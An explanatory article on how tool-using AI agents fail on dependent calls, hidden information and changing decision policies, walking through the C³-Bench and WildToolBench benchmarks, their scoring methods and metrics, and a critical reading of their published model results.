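# How tool-using AI agents fail when tools depend on each other, information is hidden and the right way of acting changes

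## How a tool-using agent decides, and three ways its decisions go wrong

A tool-using agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling other software. On its own, a language model only produces text, so developers give it tools, which are functions for actions such as looking up a forecast, searching a database, sending an email or charging a card. The model runs in a loop. At each step, it reads the conversation, including the results of any earlier tool calls, and either calls a tool or answers. Researchers measure how well agents carry out tasks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method.

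Many failures of tool-using agents come from the decisions they make between calls. The agent must decide which call to make first, which fact from earlier in the conversation to include in it, and whether a call is the right response at all. *C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a test built around these three difficulties.

### The loop

Suppose a traveller, Mara, writes to a travel assistant that has a weather tool, a flight tool and a calendar tool. Before the conversation starts, the application that runs the assistant gives the model a description of each tool, with its name, a sentence or two on what it does, and the arguments it takes. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message, the instructions that precede the conversation, and count towards the limit on how much text the model can read at once. As Anthropic's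 *How tool use works* explains, the model never receives the code behind a tool that the developer has written, only the description and the results that come back.

Mara first asks what the weather is like in Porto. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with stated arguments. Here it requests the weather function with Porto as the city. The model cannot run functions itself, so the application reads the request, performs the lookup and adds the result, say 21 degrees and dry, to the conversation. The application then sends the tool descriptions, Mara's question, the call and the result back to the model. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* shows the same exchange in code, using San Francisco instead of Porto. The model may then call another tool, call several at once, or write an answer, which ends the loop until Mara writes again.

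Yu and colleagues divide this process into five parts: the user's request, the tools, the action (a tool call), the observation (what the call returned) and the summary (the final message to the user). The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of calls, results and messages in one run.

Because of this resending, the agent can draw only on the text in front of it and the model's general knowledge from training when it makes decisions about Mara's trip. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, write the agent's choice as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of taking action aₜ given the history hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), where each o is something the agent has read and each a is something it has done. A fact can therefore go missing either because the application left it out of the history or because the model failed to use it when it was there. Applications often leave things out deliberately.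 Yu and colleagues point out that they drop the calls and results of finished tasks, and keep only the requests and summaries, to shorten the input and speed up the reply.

### One request, three mistakes

In her second message, Mara asks whether her German plug will fit the sockets there, and the model answers from general knowledge. In her third, she asks what meetings she has on Thursday. The model makes one calendar call and finds a meeting in Berlin. In her fourth, she asks the model to book her a flight there and back for her first free weekend and put it in her calendar.

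A good travel clerk would see that "there" means Porto and that Mara has not said where she is flying from, so the clerk would ask. Suppose she answers Hamburg. The clerk next checks the calendar, which shows that she is free on 16 and 17 May, and then runs two searches, one for flights out on the 16th and one for flights back on the 17th. Neither search depends on the other's result, so the clerk can run both at the same time. The clerk then books the flights using the flight numbers from the searches, adds the trip to the calendar, and finally sends Mara a short message.

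**A flight booked before the date is known.** Suppose instead that the agent sends the calendar lookup and the flight searches in the same step, filling in the coming weekend as the date. Every call is well formed and none returns an error, but the agent books Mara a flight for a weekend when she is busy. It has ignored a tool dependency, in which one tool call needs the output or effect of another. Yu and colleagues distinguish two kinds in their instructions for generating test data. In a parameter dependency, the result of one call supplies an argument of the next, as the calendar lookup supplies the date here. In a logical dependency, nothing passes between the calls, but their order still matters. For example, the agent could add the trip to Mara's calendar as soon as it has the dates, but if the flight then turns out to be full, the calendar entry is wrong.

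Developers can remove some dependencies so that the model never has to handle them. OpenAI advises merging functions that always run in sequence, and not making the model fill in arguments that the application already has. This works for fixed sequences, but not when the right order depends on what the user asks for.

**Hidden information.** The agent may also search for flights to Berlin, the city mentioned most recently, instead of Porto, which was named three requests ago. Porto is an example of hidden information, meaning a fact that the task needs but the current request doesn't include. If the fact is earlier in the conversation, as Porto is, the agent should reread the conversation. If the user has to supply it, like the departure airport, the agent should ask Mara. If it is part of the state of the environment, like the number of seats left on the plane, the agent should call a tool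 to find out.

An agent also fails when it chooses the wrong remedy, even if that choice looks polite. In one exchange from Yu and colleagues' paper, a pilot asks for the weather at San Francisco International Airport, gets it, and then asks for weather alerts and delay information. One of the models asks which airport the pilot means, although the pilot has already named it.

**The agent calls a tool when it should ask a question.** Mara mentioned a German plug, so the agent assumes that she lives near Frankfurt and books her flight from there. The flight tool accepts the call because Frankfurt is a valid departure city. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Choosing a model* warned developers that the company's smaller models "may infer missing parameters" and recommended the larger ones for ambiguous requests.

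An agent can ask several questions and still miss the one that matters. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of human-written conversations, gives the example of a personal assistant who wants a flight to Naples for their boss. The agent asks about the departure city, dates, number of tickets and airline, but not which Naples the boss is going to. It then looks up the airport and offers flights to Italy, when the boss is going to Naples, Florida.

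### Two things called "policy"

An agent's decision policy is the kind of response it chooses for a task. Yu and colleagues count four kinds: one tool call, several tool calls, a plain reply, and a clarifying question followed by a call. They split the several-call kind into calls in sequence, calls in parallel, and a mixture of the two. Mara's four messages require, in order, one call, a plain reply, one call, and a question followed by a series of calls. The term comes loosely from reinforcement learning, where a policy is any rule that maps what an agent has seen to what it does next. In the formula above, π is a policy in that older sense.

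Other papers use "policy" to mean something different. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, a policy is a document containing the rules of an airline or a shop, which the agent has to obey. One of the airline's rules forbids changes to a basic economy ticket, so an agent asked to make one should refuse and offer to cancel and rebook. "Domain rules" is a clearer name for these, and it leaves "decision policy" for the choice between calling a tool, asking a question and replying.

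The right decision policy can change from message to message, as it does for Mara, and an agent that has just made three successful calls may make a fourth when it should have stopped to ask. Domain rules can change too, when an organisation revises them, sometimes while a task is under way. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, complain that most evaluations assume a "clean interface", in which the rules are stated and stable, the tools are reliable and success has a single explicit definition. Their counterexamples include a delivery to a hospital room, where permissions and quiet hours apply although nobody mentions them, and a tool update that changes the tool's behaviour halfway through a job. Both kinds of change can also affect the same request. If the airline starts to require a customer's confirmation before every booking,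 a request that the agent used to handle with a series of calls now requires a question first.

### What the agent cannot see

Deciding is harder for the agent because it sees only messages and tool outputs, not the whole situation. Researchers call this partial observability, and many model an agent's work as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of acting step by step on incomplete evidence. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes the work as a cycle of observing, reasoning and acting.

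Papers differ slightly on what is hidden from the agent. *U-Fold* (2026) divides the full state into the state of the database, which the agent learns about through tool outputs, and the state of the user, which it learns about through what the user writes. Zhou and colleagues add the code of every tool and the health of the services that run the tools. In Mara's case, the hidden part therefore includes her free weekends until the agent looks them up, her home city until she mentions it, and the fact that the flight server is about to time out, which no question or lookup would have revealed in advance.

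Tool outputs also go stale. If a search returns two free seats and someone else takes them a minute later, the agent's text still lists them as free, and the agent finds out only when the booking fails.

### Robustness as a difference

A single score doesn't show which of these things went wrong. If an agent completes 60 of 100 bookings, the other 40 may have failed because of a dependency, a forgotten city, a missed question or a badly described tool. Researchers therefore run the same tasks under two conditions and compare the results. An agent is robust to a change if its success rate drops little when the change occurs, provided a competent agent would have coped with it. For Mara's booking, the fourth message could name Porto in one version and say "there" in the other, with everything else the same. Any difference in success that remains across many such pairs comes from having to find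 the city in the conversation.

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark by altering 199 clean requests one way at a time, for example with a typing error in the user's message, a second tool of the same name, or a time-out in place of the first result. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka first tested agents with all the disturbances active and then with one at a time, because they could not tell which disturbance had caused a drop in performance when several were active.

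A drop in an agent's score is hard to interpret without the starting score. An agent that falls from 80 per cent to 60 loses twice as many points as one that falls from 40 to 30, but both keep three quarters of their original score. An agent that fails nearly every task in both conditions also counts as robust by this definition, because its score has little room to fall.

### Scoring the route or the result

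Success has two common definitions. In path matching, the scorer compares the agent's calls, step by step, with a list of all acceptable sequences. Once Mara has said Hamburg, her booking takes five calls: the calendar lookup, the two flight searches, the booking and the calendar entry. The dependencies allow three orders, because the agent can run the searches in parallel, outbound first or return first. The parallel order takes four steps and the others take five. If the agent searches for the outbound flight alone, the scorer rules out the parallel and return-first orders and checks the remaining calls against the outbound-first order. A call that fits no remaining order ends the run as a failure. For *Multi-Mission Tool Bench*, the forerunner of C³-Bench, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people mark the dependencies and then used an algorithm to generate every order they permit, including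 those with parallel steps. The list also shows which order is shortest, so the same method measures efficiency.

End-state scoring ignores the steps an agent takes. After the conversation, the scorer compares the final state of the database with the correct one, which in Mara's case has two seats in her name and one entry on 16 and 17 May. Yao and colleagues score their agents this way and also check that the replies contain any facts the customer asked for. The method works only if there is a single correct final state, but there are two if two flights suit Mara equally well. Yao and colleagues dealt with this by rewriting each customer's instructions after trial runs until they allowed only one outcome.

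Path matching and end-state scoring make different mistakes. If the agent checks the weather in Porto once more before it books, this does no harm and end-state scoring passes it, but path matching fails it because the extra call is not on any list of expected calls. If the agent guesses Hamburg without asking and happens to be right, path matching catches the missing question, but end-state scoring does not, because the database is correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own test, where an agent can process a return without the confirmation that the shop's rules require and still earn full marks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that end-state scoring also overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

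Requests for information pose another problem because they don't change the database, so an agent that does nothing also ends in the correct state. The grader in *TRACER* (2026) therefore also requires certain lookups when a task changes nothing. A grader can also compromise by checking for milestones along the way and for events that must never happen, without prescribing every step. The comparison of benchmarks in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) lists ToolSandbox as one that does this.

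### A correct past or the agent's own

What a score means also depends on how the test handles earlier exchanges. To test the fourth message, researchers can give every model the same three completed exchanges, all correct, and grade only what it does next. Or they can have each model handle the conversation from the start, so that whatever it did earlier carries over into the fourth exchange.

Yu and colleagues give the agent a correct history at each turn, so that an early error does not affect later turns. Alkhouli and colleagues do the same and describe the alternatives. One is a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. It can respond to whatever the agent does, but it makes errors of its own, which can be mistaken for the agent's. User messages written in advance avoid that problem, but they fit only one course of conversation, so an agent that reasonably takes another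 is penalised. Replaying a correct history isolates the decision at each turn but does not show how an agent recovers from its own errors.

The same choice exists within a single task. *TRACER* uses two regimes. In "teacher-forcing", the evaluators record the agent's selection but put the correct call into the history. In "free-running", the agent's own call stays in the history, so errors compound. If Mara's agent picks the wrong weekend under teacher-forcing, it loses one mark and the flight searches still use the right dates. Under free-running, it searches, books and writes the calendar entry for the wrong weekend.

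*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) takes a middle position. Its method takes finished conversations, keeps the user's messages fixed and changes the model's earlier replies to measure how much they affected the final answer. One variant changes a single turn at a time. This separates the effect of the agent's earlier replies from the difficulty of the task. The method cannot show how the user would have reacted to the changed replies. A real Mara, for example, would have objected at once if she had seen "flights to Berlin".

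Path matching is often used with a replayed history, and end-state scoring with a live simulated user. The same agent can fail under one combination and pass under the other. For example, an agent might reserve the wrong weekend, notice the mistake, cancel and book the right one. It fails path matching at the first wrong call, but may pass end-state scoring in a live run, provided the cancelled reservation leaves no trace in the database.

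## C³-Bench: how one test isolates the three failures

C³-Bench combines path matching with a replayed, correct history, so each test depends on how the agent handles a single request. Tencent's Hunyuan team built it in two stages. In April 2025, Yu and colleagues published Multi-Mission Tool Bench, a set of 1,024 tests of one to four related user requests each, and ran 24 models on it. A month later, *C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorted the tests by the difficulty they pose, added a second way of running them and raised the number of models to 49. The tests appear to be the same, because for two models, Doubao-1.5-pro and Mistral Large, the two papers' scores by task type match to the second decimal.

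There are 256 tests of each length. The scorer grades only the last request. Challenge 1 consists of the 256 tests whose last request needs several tool calls. Challenge 2 consists of the 768 tests with two or more requests, all of which hide some information. Challenge 3 runs those 768 again with a fuller history. The challenges overlap, so a three-request test whose last request needs several tool calls belongs to all three.

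### Four responses in one dialogue

One dialogue in Yu and colleagues' paper covers all four decision policies. The user first asks the agent to lay a polygon over a map named "GlobalMap", using two pairs of coordinates, which takes one call. The user then asks for titled markers at "these two coordinate points", so the agent has to take the coordinates from the first request and make two calls. The third request, "Mark one more for me", gives neither a place nor a title, so the agent should ask for them. Finally, the user wants to add the map to their own mapping software. None of the tools can do this, so the agent should explain why in a plain reply.

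The two marker calls don't depend on each other, so the agent can send them together. This is the parallel form of a multi-tool task. In the serial form, each call has to wait for the one before it. To look up the history of Nyungwe Forest National Park in Rwanda, for example, the agent needs one call to find the park's number in the database and another that uses the number to fetch the details. Other tasks mix the two forms. When a user asks about Kigali City Tower and for a list of the districts in Rwanda's Southern Province, the agent must get the list of provinces before requesting the districts, but it can fetch the districts and the tower's details in the same step.

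The three forms are far from equally common. In the C³-Bench paper, every score on serial tasks is a multiple of 6.25 per cent, or one sixteenth, which fits a group of only 16 tasks. A single serial task therefore moves a model's serial score by more than six points. The scores on the other two forms suggest 157 parallel and 84 mixed tasks. The three counts add up to 257 instead of 256, so one task may be counted twice.

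From the second request onwards, every request leaves out something the agent needs. Yu and colleagues chose this because, according to logs of real conversations and earlier research, about 80 per cent of users modify or extend an earlier request, often without repeating the details. The test hides information in three ways:

- **Omission.** The user leaves the fact out. After seeing a rainy weekend forecast for Chicago, a user asks the agent to "check Las Vegas again", without mentioning the weather or the weekend.
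- **Reference.** The user points back to the fact. On the project's public page, Tencent Hunyuan's *C³-Bench*, a user who has received a list of wallpapers asks who uploaded "the third wallpaper". The agent has to find the third item in the list and pass its number, 778899, to the tool.
- **Distant context.** The fact lies several exchanges back, or the agent has to combine facts from several earlier tasks.

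Omission and reference are sometimes hard to tell apart. When a player who has just sold 20 dragon helms writes "Sell 10 more", Yu and colleagues class this as a reference, although the player has left out the words "dragon helms". Judging by the scores in the C³-Bench paper, 349 tests contain a reference, 240 an omission and 179 distant context.

### Role-playing models and five experts

The team started with descriptions of about 1,600 tools from public web services. A language model rewrote the ones that lacked necessary detail. One weather tool, for instance, worked only for Spain, but this was missing from the descriptions of its three functions, so an agent could not tell which locations it accepted.

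Models from Tencent's Hunyuan family then acted out the conversations in five roles. The user role wrote the requests and answered questions. The planner decided which calls to make, the tool role invented their results, and the AI role wrote the replies that the user saw. A checker looked for mistakes in the planner's decisions and sent them back for correction. The team fixed the sequence of decision policies before the models wrote anything. For the map dialogue, the team instructed the user role to write a request that needed one call, then one that needed several, and so on. For later requests, the instructions also specified how to hide information. The user role wrote several candidates each time, and human experts picked one and revised it.

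The benchmark stores the invented results and returns them when the agent makes the right calls, instead of running real web services. Researchers can therefore repeat the test without needing access keys or worrying that a service has changed. But the benchmark has no result to return for a call outside the reference answer, even a harmless one.

According to Tencent Hunyuan, four researchers and one senior expert spent about a month correcting the dialogues. They corrected each round of requests and answers across all the dialogues before the models generated the next, so that a later correction would not disrupt the rest of a dialogue. Yu and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 62 per cent in the raw output to 78 per cent after the researchers checked their own single tasks, 86 per cent after they checked whole dialogues, 94 per cent after they checked each other's work and 100 per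 cent after the senior expert's review.

There are reasons to doubt the last figure. According to the paper, the senior expert reviewed the disputed cases and a random 10 per cent of the approved ones, but according to the project page, the expert checked all of them. The map dialogue also contains an error. When the agent asks where to put the third marker, the user gives the coordinates of San Francisco in the wrong order, and the reference call places the marker at latitude 122.4194, although latitudes cannot exceed 90. An agent that noticed the mistake and swapped the numbers would not match the reference answer.

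Some reference answers also depend on rules the planner followed when creating them. It could work out a country's code or a city's approximate coordinates from the name, but had to ask the user for timestamps and identification numbers. These rules determine whether the correct response is a tool call or a question, but they are missing from the prompt that Yu and colleagues print for testing models without built-in tool calling.

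The exchange with the pilot at San Francisco International Airport shows how debatable this can be. The alerts tool needs a region, and the answer Yu and colleagues mark as correct uses the airport's code, SFO. OpenAI's o1 instead asked for a region code, giving the Oakland air traffic control centre's code as an example. Yu and colleagues mark this reply as wrong and attribute such errors to an uneven command of the decision policies. But an airport is not obviously a region, and a careful human assistant might have asked the same question.

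### Scoring a slide deck

Yu and colleagues explain their scoring with an example in which a user wants a slide deck about popular films. The agent has four tools. Tool 0 creates the presentation, tool 1 retrieves a ranking of films, tool 2 gathers details about a film and tool 3 turns the details into slides. Tool 2 needs the output of tool 1, and tool 3 needs the outputs of tools 0 and 2.

To list every legal path, the scoring algorithm first finds the tools that aren't waiting for anything, here 0 and 1. The agent may call either of them alone or both together, so the algorithm follows all three options. After each one, it works out which tools have become available and branches again, until it has used every tool. For the slide deck, this gives five paths:

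| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 and 2 together | 3 | |
| E | 0 and 1 together | 2 | 3 | |

Paths D and E are the shortest, with three steps each. No path can be shorter, because tools 1, 2 and 3 have to run one after another.

Suppose the agent calls tool 1 first. The scorer removes A and E, which start differently. If the agent then calls tool 0 by itself, the scorer removes C and D, leaving only B, so the agent must call tool 2 and then tool 3. If it does, it completes the task correctly but takes one step more than necessary. If it calls tool 3 before it has any film details, the call matches no remaining path and the task fails.

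The number of paths grows quickly when tools are independent. In one of the parallel tasks, an English teacher wants the definition, pronunciation, example sentences and pictures for the word "innovation". This takes four independent calls, and the algorithm's rules allow 75 ways of ordering and grouping them. Only one of the 75 makes all four calls in a single step. Earlier benchmarks such as TaskBench and WorfBench scored an agent's plan by its similarity to one annotated answer, which penalised agents for choosing a different but equally valid order.

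While the agent is working, the scorer checks only the names of the tools it calls. According to Tencent Hunyuan, a matching name is enough for the run to continue, and a second program analyses the arguments afterwards. An agent that looks up the wrong film in step 2 can therefore still receive the stored details of the right one. The mistake counts against the agent but doesn't affect the next call, as it would in real use.

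Two further measures give more detail than a pass or a fail. **Accomplished progress** (AP) is the proportion of the required steps that the agent gets right before its calls no longer fit any legal path. In a four-step task, an agent that calls tools 1 and 0 correctly and then calls tool 3 too early scores 50 per cent. Yu and colleagues calculate AP for serial and mixed tasks, where the order matters. The published figures suggest that they pool all 597 steps, 53 from serial tasks and 544 from mixed ones. AP therefore almost entirely measures performance on mixed tasks, and long tasks count for more than short ones.

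The **optimal path rate** (OP Rate) is the share of tasks that an agent completes by one of the shortest paths. It covers parallel and mixed tasks, since a purely serial task has only one path. Failed tasks remain in the total, so the rate measures accuracy as well as efficiency. An agent that solves half of the tasks, always by a shortest path, scores 50 per cent, while one that never makes parallel calls scores zero even if it solves every task.

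### The same tasks with earlier calls restored

In Challenge 2, the agent sees the user's earlier requests and the final replies to them, but not the tool calls in between. Yu and colleagues write the agent's response to task i as

Pᵢ = θ(gᵢ | g₁, s₁, …, gᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₋₁),

where θ is the model, each g is a request and each s is the reply that summarised the outcome. Challenge 3 puts the correct calls and their results, P₁ to Pᵢ₋₁, back into the history. The last request stays the same.

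The purpose is to see whether earlier decisions influence the next one. Yu and colleagues count how often the correct decision policy changes during a dialogue and call this the policy transition frequency:

PTF = Σ 𝟙[type(Pᵢ) ≠ type(Pᵢ₊₁)], for i from 1 to n − 1.

The expression in brackets is 1 if two neighbouring tasks need different kinds of response and 0 if they need the same kind. The map dialogue needs one call, several calls, a question and a plain reply, so its PTF is 3. A dialogue that needs one call for every task has a PTF of 0, however long it is.

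Each of the 768 tasks now has two results, one from each challenge. Suppose that a model produces the following numbers, which are invented:

| | Right in Challenge 3 | Wrong in Challenge 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in Challenge 2** | 300 (RR) | 60 (RW) |
| **Wrong in Challenge 2** | 114 (WR) | 294 (WW) |

The volatility factor (VF) is the proportion of tasks on which the result changed:

VF = (RW + WR) / (RR + RW + WR + WW) = 174 / 768 = 22.7 per cent.

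Yu and colleagues treat a high VF as a sign of low robustness, although VF counts improvements as well as failures. In this example, 114 of the 174 changes are improvements. Some changes would also occur if the model took the same test twice. Yu and colleagues left commercial models at their default settings, which normally include some randomness in word choice.

The debiased descent direction (DDD) is meant to show which way the results moved:

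DDD = (RW / WR) × (1 / Acc₂).

Acc₂ is the proportion of tasks that the model got right in both challenges, here 300 out of 768, or 39.1 per cent. Despite its name, it is not the accuracy in Challenge 2, which would be 360 out of 768, or 46.9 per cent. Yu and colleagues divide by Acc₂ because a model that fails most tasks in Challenge 2 has few correct answers to lose and many wrong ones to improve, which pushes RW / WR down.

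In the example, RW / WR is 0.53 and DDD is about 1.35. The model's accuracy rose from 46.9 to 53.9 per cent, so a DDD above 1 does not necessarily mean that a model got worse. If equal numbers of tasks had moved in each direction, with 300 still right both times, DDD would have been 2.56. For a model that got 60 per cent of tasks right both times, equal movement would give 1.67. No fixed value of DDD means "no change", so a single figure is hard to interpret on its own.

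Yu and colleagues therefore group the tasks by PTF and calculate DDD for each group. If DDD rises with the number of transitions, they conclude that frequent switching harms the model. If it stays level, they call the model insensitive to switching. This use of the measure makes more sense, but DDD could also rise if the groups with more transitions were harder and so had a lower Acc₂. With RW / WR, the balance between new failures and improvements, constant at 0.53, a fall in Acc₂ from 45 to 35 per cent would raise DDD from 1.17 to 1.50.

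Besides reminding the agent of its earlier decisions, restoring the calls gives it worked examples of correct tool calls, along with results that the replies may have shortened. These can help the agent while the pattern of its past decisions misleads it. VF and DDD measure the combined effect, which may be why accuracy can rise in a test that Yu and colleagues designed to disturb the agent.

### Patterns, length and distance

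Four decision policies give 4² = 16 possible patterns for two tasks, 4³ = 64 for three and 4⁴ = 256 for four. C³-Bench includes all 336. Its closest rival was version 3 of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calling. By Yu and colleagues' count, BFCL covered 39.7 per cent of the patterns of up to four tasks (135 of 340, if single tasks also count as patterns). Only 15.7 per cent of BFCL's tasks were related to earlier ones, while in C³-Bench every task after the first was.

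According to the same comparison, BFCL does not test serial calls. But *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that evaluates both serial and parallel calls and includes multi-step tasks. The text of the Tencent team's later paper includes sequential calls in BFCL's coverage, but its table does not. C³-Bench plausibly covers more, since it was built pattern by pattern, but the figures for BFCL come from a competitor.

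Covering every pattern leaves only one dialogue for each, since there are 256 four-task patterns and 256 four-task dialogues. If a model fails the dialogue that goes from a single call to several calls, then a question, then a reply, the cause could be the sequence, the mapping tools or the wording of the last request. Only averages over many patterns can provide evidence about switching.

The 1,024 tests may also be less independent than their number suggests. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, WildToolBench, which has 256 dialogues of four tasks each. For models in both papers' detailed results, such as GPT-4o and o1, the scores at each position in a dialogue match the C³-Bench scores for tests of the corresponding length. The two-task tests therefore seem to be the openings of the four-task dialogues, so an unclear first request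 could affect four tests.

Grouping by PTF averages over many dialogues, but it also sorts them by length. If each pattern of a given length has the same number of tests, the 768 divide as follows:

| Policy transitions | Two tasks | Three tasks | Four tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 84 |
| 1 | 192 | 96 | 36 | 324 |
| 2 | 0 | 144 | 108 | 252 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 108 |

Dialogues without a transition average 2.3 tasks, and three quarters of them have only two, while all those with three transitions have four. A model that struggles with long histories could therefore appear to struggle with switching. Comparing only four-task dialogues would remove this problem, but just four of them have no transition, too few to calculate a meaningful DDD.

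The distant-context tests have a similar problem. According to Tencent Hunyuan, the researchers added requests that rely on distant context to the third and fourth tasks to make the test harder. These tests are therefore longer on average than tests with an omission or a reference, and their last request may also draw on several earlier tasks. Either difference, like the distance itself, could lower their scores. The published scores for each way of hiding information combine tests of all lengths, but researchers could make a fairer comparison by using only tests of the same length. At least 333 of the 512 tests with three or four tasks hide information by omission or reference, and these could be compared with distant-context tests of equal length.

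Tool dependencies are even harder to isolate, because the serial and mixed tasks have different subjects and tools from the parallel ones. The mixed tasks are also longer, with about six and a half scored steps each, compared with just over three in the serial tasks. To measure the effect of a dependency alone, researchers would need pairs of tasks that differ only in whether one call needs another's result. In the slide-deck example, one version could include the film's title in the request, so that the agent could call tool 2 without first getting a result from tool 1.

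## What 49 and then 57 models did on the C³-Bench tasks

The best of the 49 models got just over half of the tests right. When Yu and colleagues tested the models in spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 425 of 768 tests right (55.34 per cent) on Challenge 3, where the history includes the correct earlier calls. OpenAI's o1 got 424 right (55.21 per cent).

These totals combine very different skills, because the benchmark has equal numbers of tests for each decision policy. The paper gives full results for 19 models. On average, they handled plain replies well but did badly when they had to make several tool calls or ask a question first. The percentages below cover all 1,024 tests, including single-task tests.

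| Correct response | Average of 19 models | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reply | 75.4 | 94.9 | 81.3 |
| One tool call | 53.2 | 56.6 | 57.4 |
| Several tool calls | 30.2 | 40.2 | 44.1 |
| Question, then a call | 29.4 | 52.3 | 34.4 |

Gemini came first because it did better on tasks that call for a reply or a question. GPT-4.1 did slightly better than Gemini on both kinds of task where the model calls a tool straight away. A model can get a quarter of the marks while hardly using tools. Hammer2.1-1.5B, a very small model trained for tool calling, scored 25.78 per cent on Challenge 3, although it got only 4.7 per cent of the one-call tasks and 1.6 per cent of the several-call tasks right.

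Small differences between models mean little. The 256 single-task tests have no history to restore, so for them Challenge 3 repeats Challenge 2. The 19 models averaged 59.8 per cent both times, but individual models gained or lost up to three points. Scores can differ by much more between papers. In Yu and colleagues' paper on Multi-Mission Tool Bench, o1 got 162 of 256 one-call tasks right (63.28 per cent). The same dated version of o1 got 123 in Challenge 2, which appears to be the same test. GPT-4o got 140 both times, so the cause is unclear. The earlier paper's percentages for two DeepSeek models don't convert to whole numbers out of 256, which suggests that those runs were incomplete.

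### The same tests, counted in fours

A year later, Yu and colleagues published results for 57 models on WildToolBench and reported that none got more than 15 per cent of its sessions right. A session is a dialogue of four tasks, and it counts as correct only if the model gets all four right.

WildToolBench is not an independent check on C³-Bench. All 19 models with full results in the C³-Bench paper have exactly the same scores at each dialogue position in both papers. New runs would almost certainly have produced different figures, so Yu and colleagues must have reused the old ones. On WildToolBench's code page, they also describe the same data-generation framework as for C³-Bench and illustrate it with the same wallpaper dialogue. WildToolBench adds later models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, xAI's Grok 4, and two Chinese models with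 downloadable weights, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

The 15 per cent headline is mostly a matter of arithmetic. If a model's success on one task were unrelated to its success on the others, its session accuracy would be the product of its four per-task rates:

| Model | Tasks 1 to 4 (% right) | Product | Session accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 69.5, 60.9, 55.9, 48.8 | 11.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5 | 62.1, 50.0, 45.3, 39.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
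| GPT-4o | 72.7, 55.1, 46.1, 45.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3, 56.6, 53.5, 44.5 | 9.5 | 14.1 |

For o1 and GPT-5, the product is within half a point of the actual figure. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more sessions than the product predicts, so their successes were more concentrated in certain dialogues.

A session score of 15 per cent corresponds to about 62 per cent on each task, and a model that got 90 per cent of tasks right would complete about 66 per cent of its sessions. Low session accuracy therefore doesn't mean that agents get much worse as a conversation goes on. The test could hardly detect such a decline, since every task starts from a correct history. In the same run, the best model by this measure, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, got 61 per cent of single tasks and 14.5 per cent of sessions right.

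### Calls that depend on each other

In the C³-Bench paper, Yu and colleagues attribute to tool dependencies a loss of 28.7 percentage points in accuracy between groups of tasks. In their table of multi-tool results, the models average 46.6 per cent on parallel tasks, 23.6 on serial tasks and 14.3 on mixed ones. The sentence that reports the loss swaps the labels and so describes parallel tasks as harder than serial ones. The table shows the opposite for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

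On average, the models solved about 16 per cent of the serial and mixed tasks combined, so they solved independent calls three times as often as dependent ones. But length matters as well as dependency, and mixed tasks have about twice as many steps as serial ones. If every step had the same independent chance of success, the models would need to get about 65 per cent of steps right to reach their serial score and about 74 per cent to reach their mixed score. By this rough calculation, they did no worse on each step of a mixed task, and the extra length alone could explain why they solved fewer of them.

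Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 10 of the 16 or so serial tasks right. Its score of 62.5 per cent was by far the highest in the table. The next-best models got five right and o1 got two. With so few tasks, a 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude's true success rate runs from roughly 35 to 85 per cent.

Claude's accomplished progress is better evidence of its strength. It completed about 380 of the 597 steps in serial and mixed tasks, compared with 275 for GPT-4.1, the next best in the table. It also had the highest score on mixed tasks, at 25 per cent.

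Claude's optimal path rate is zero because it made its calls one at a time. Yu and colleagues conclude that Claude cannot make parallel calls. That is slightly too strong, because Claude completed one of the 241 parallel and mixed tasks in Challenge 2 by a shortest path.

Calling one tool at a time may help with dependencies, since an agent that waits for each result can't send the next call too early. In the WildToolBench results, o3 works in almost the same way and has the second-highest accomplished progress of any model, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But calling one tool at a time is not enough on its own, because o4-mini also has an optimal path rate of zero and completed only 39 per cent of the steps.

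Most of the stronger models took a shortest path on nearly all the tasks they solved. GPT-4.1 solved 109 parallel and mixed tasks, 105 of them by a shortest path. ToolACE2-8B, a small model trained for tool use, solved 92 but took unnecessary steps in 39 of them.

### Facts from earlier in the conversation

In Challenge 2, all 19 models did worst when the missing fact came from distant context. They averaged 39.9 per cent on references, 39.0 on omissions and 30.0 on distant context. Yu and colleagues report that distant context lowered scores by 11.0 points, but for these 19 models the drop is closer to ten.

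Part of the loss arises because the distant-context tests are longer. If all of them have three or four tasks, the models' average on the other tests of that length works out at 36.8 per cent, and the gap shrinks to about seven points. Having to combine facts from several tasks may explain some of the rest.

Yu and colleagues also report that each added task costs 10.1 points. The loss is far from even:

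| Tasks in the dialogue | Average accuracy in Challenge 2 (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | |
| 2 | 43.1 | −16.6 |
| 3 | 36.5 | −6.7 |
| 4 | 32.3 | −4.1 |

More than half of the drop in performance occurs at the second task, when requests start to leave out information. The third and fourth tasks add length and rely on more distant facts, but performance falls much less. The drop therefore seems to come mainly from having to fill in missing details from the conversation.

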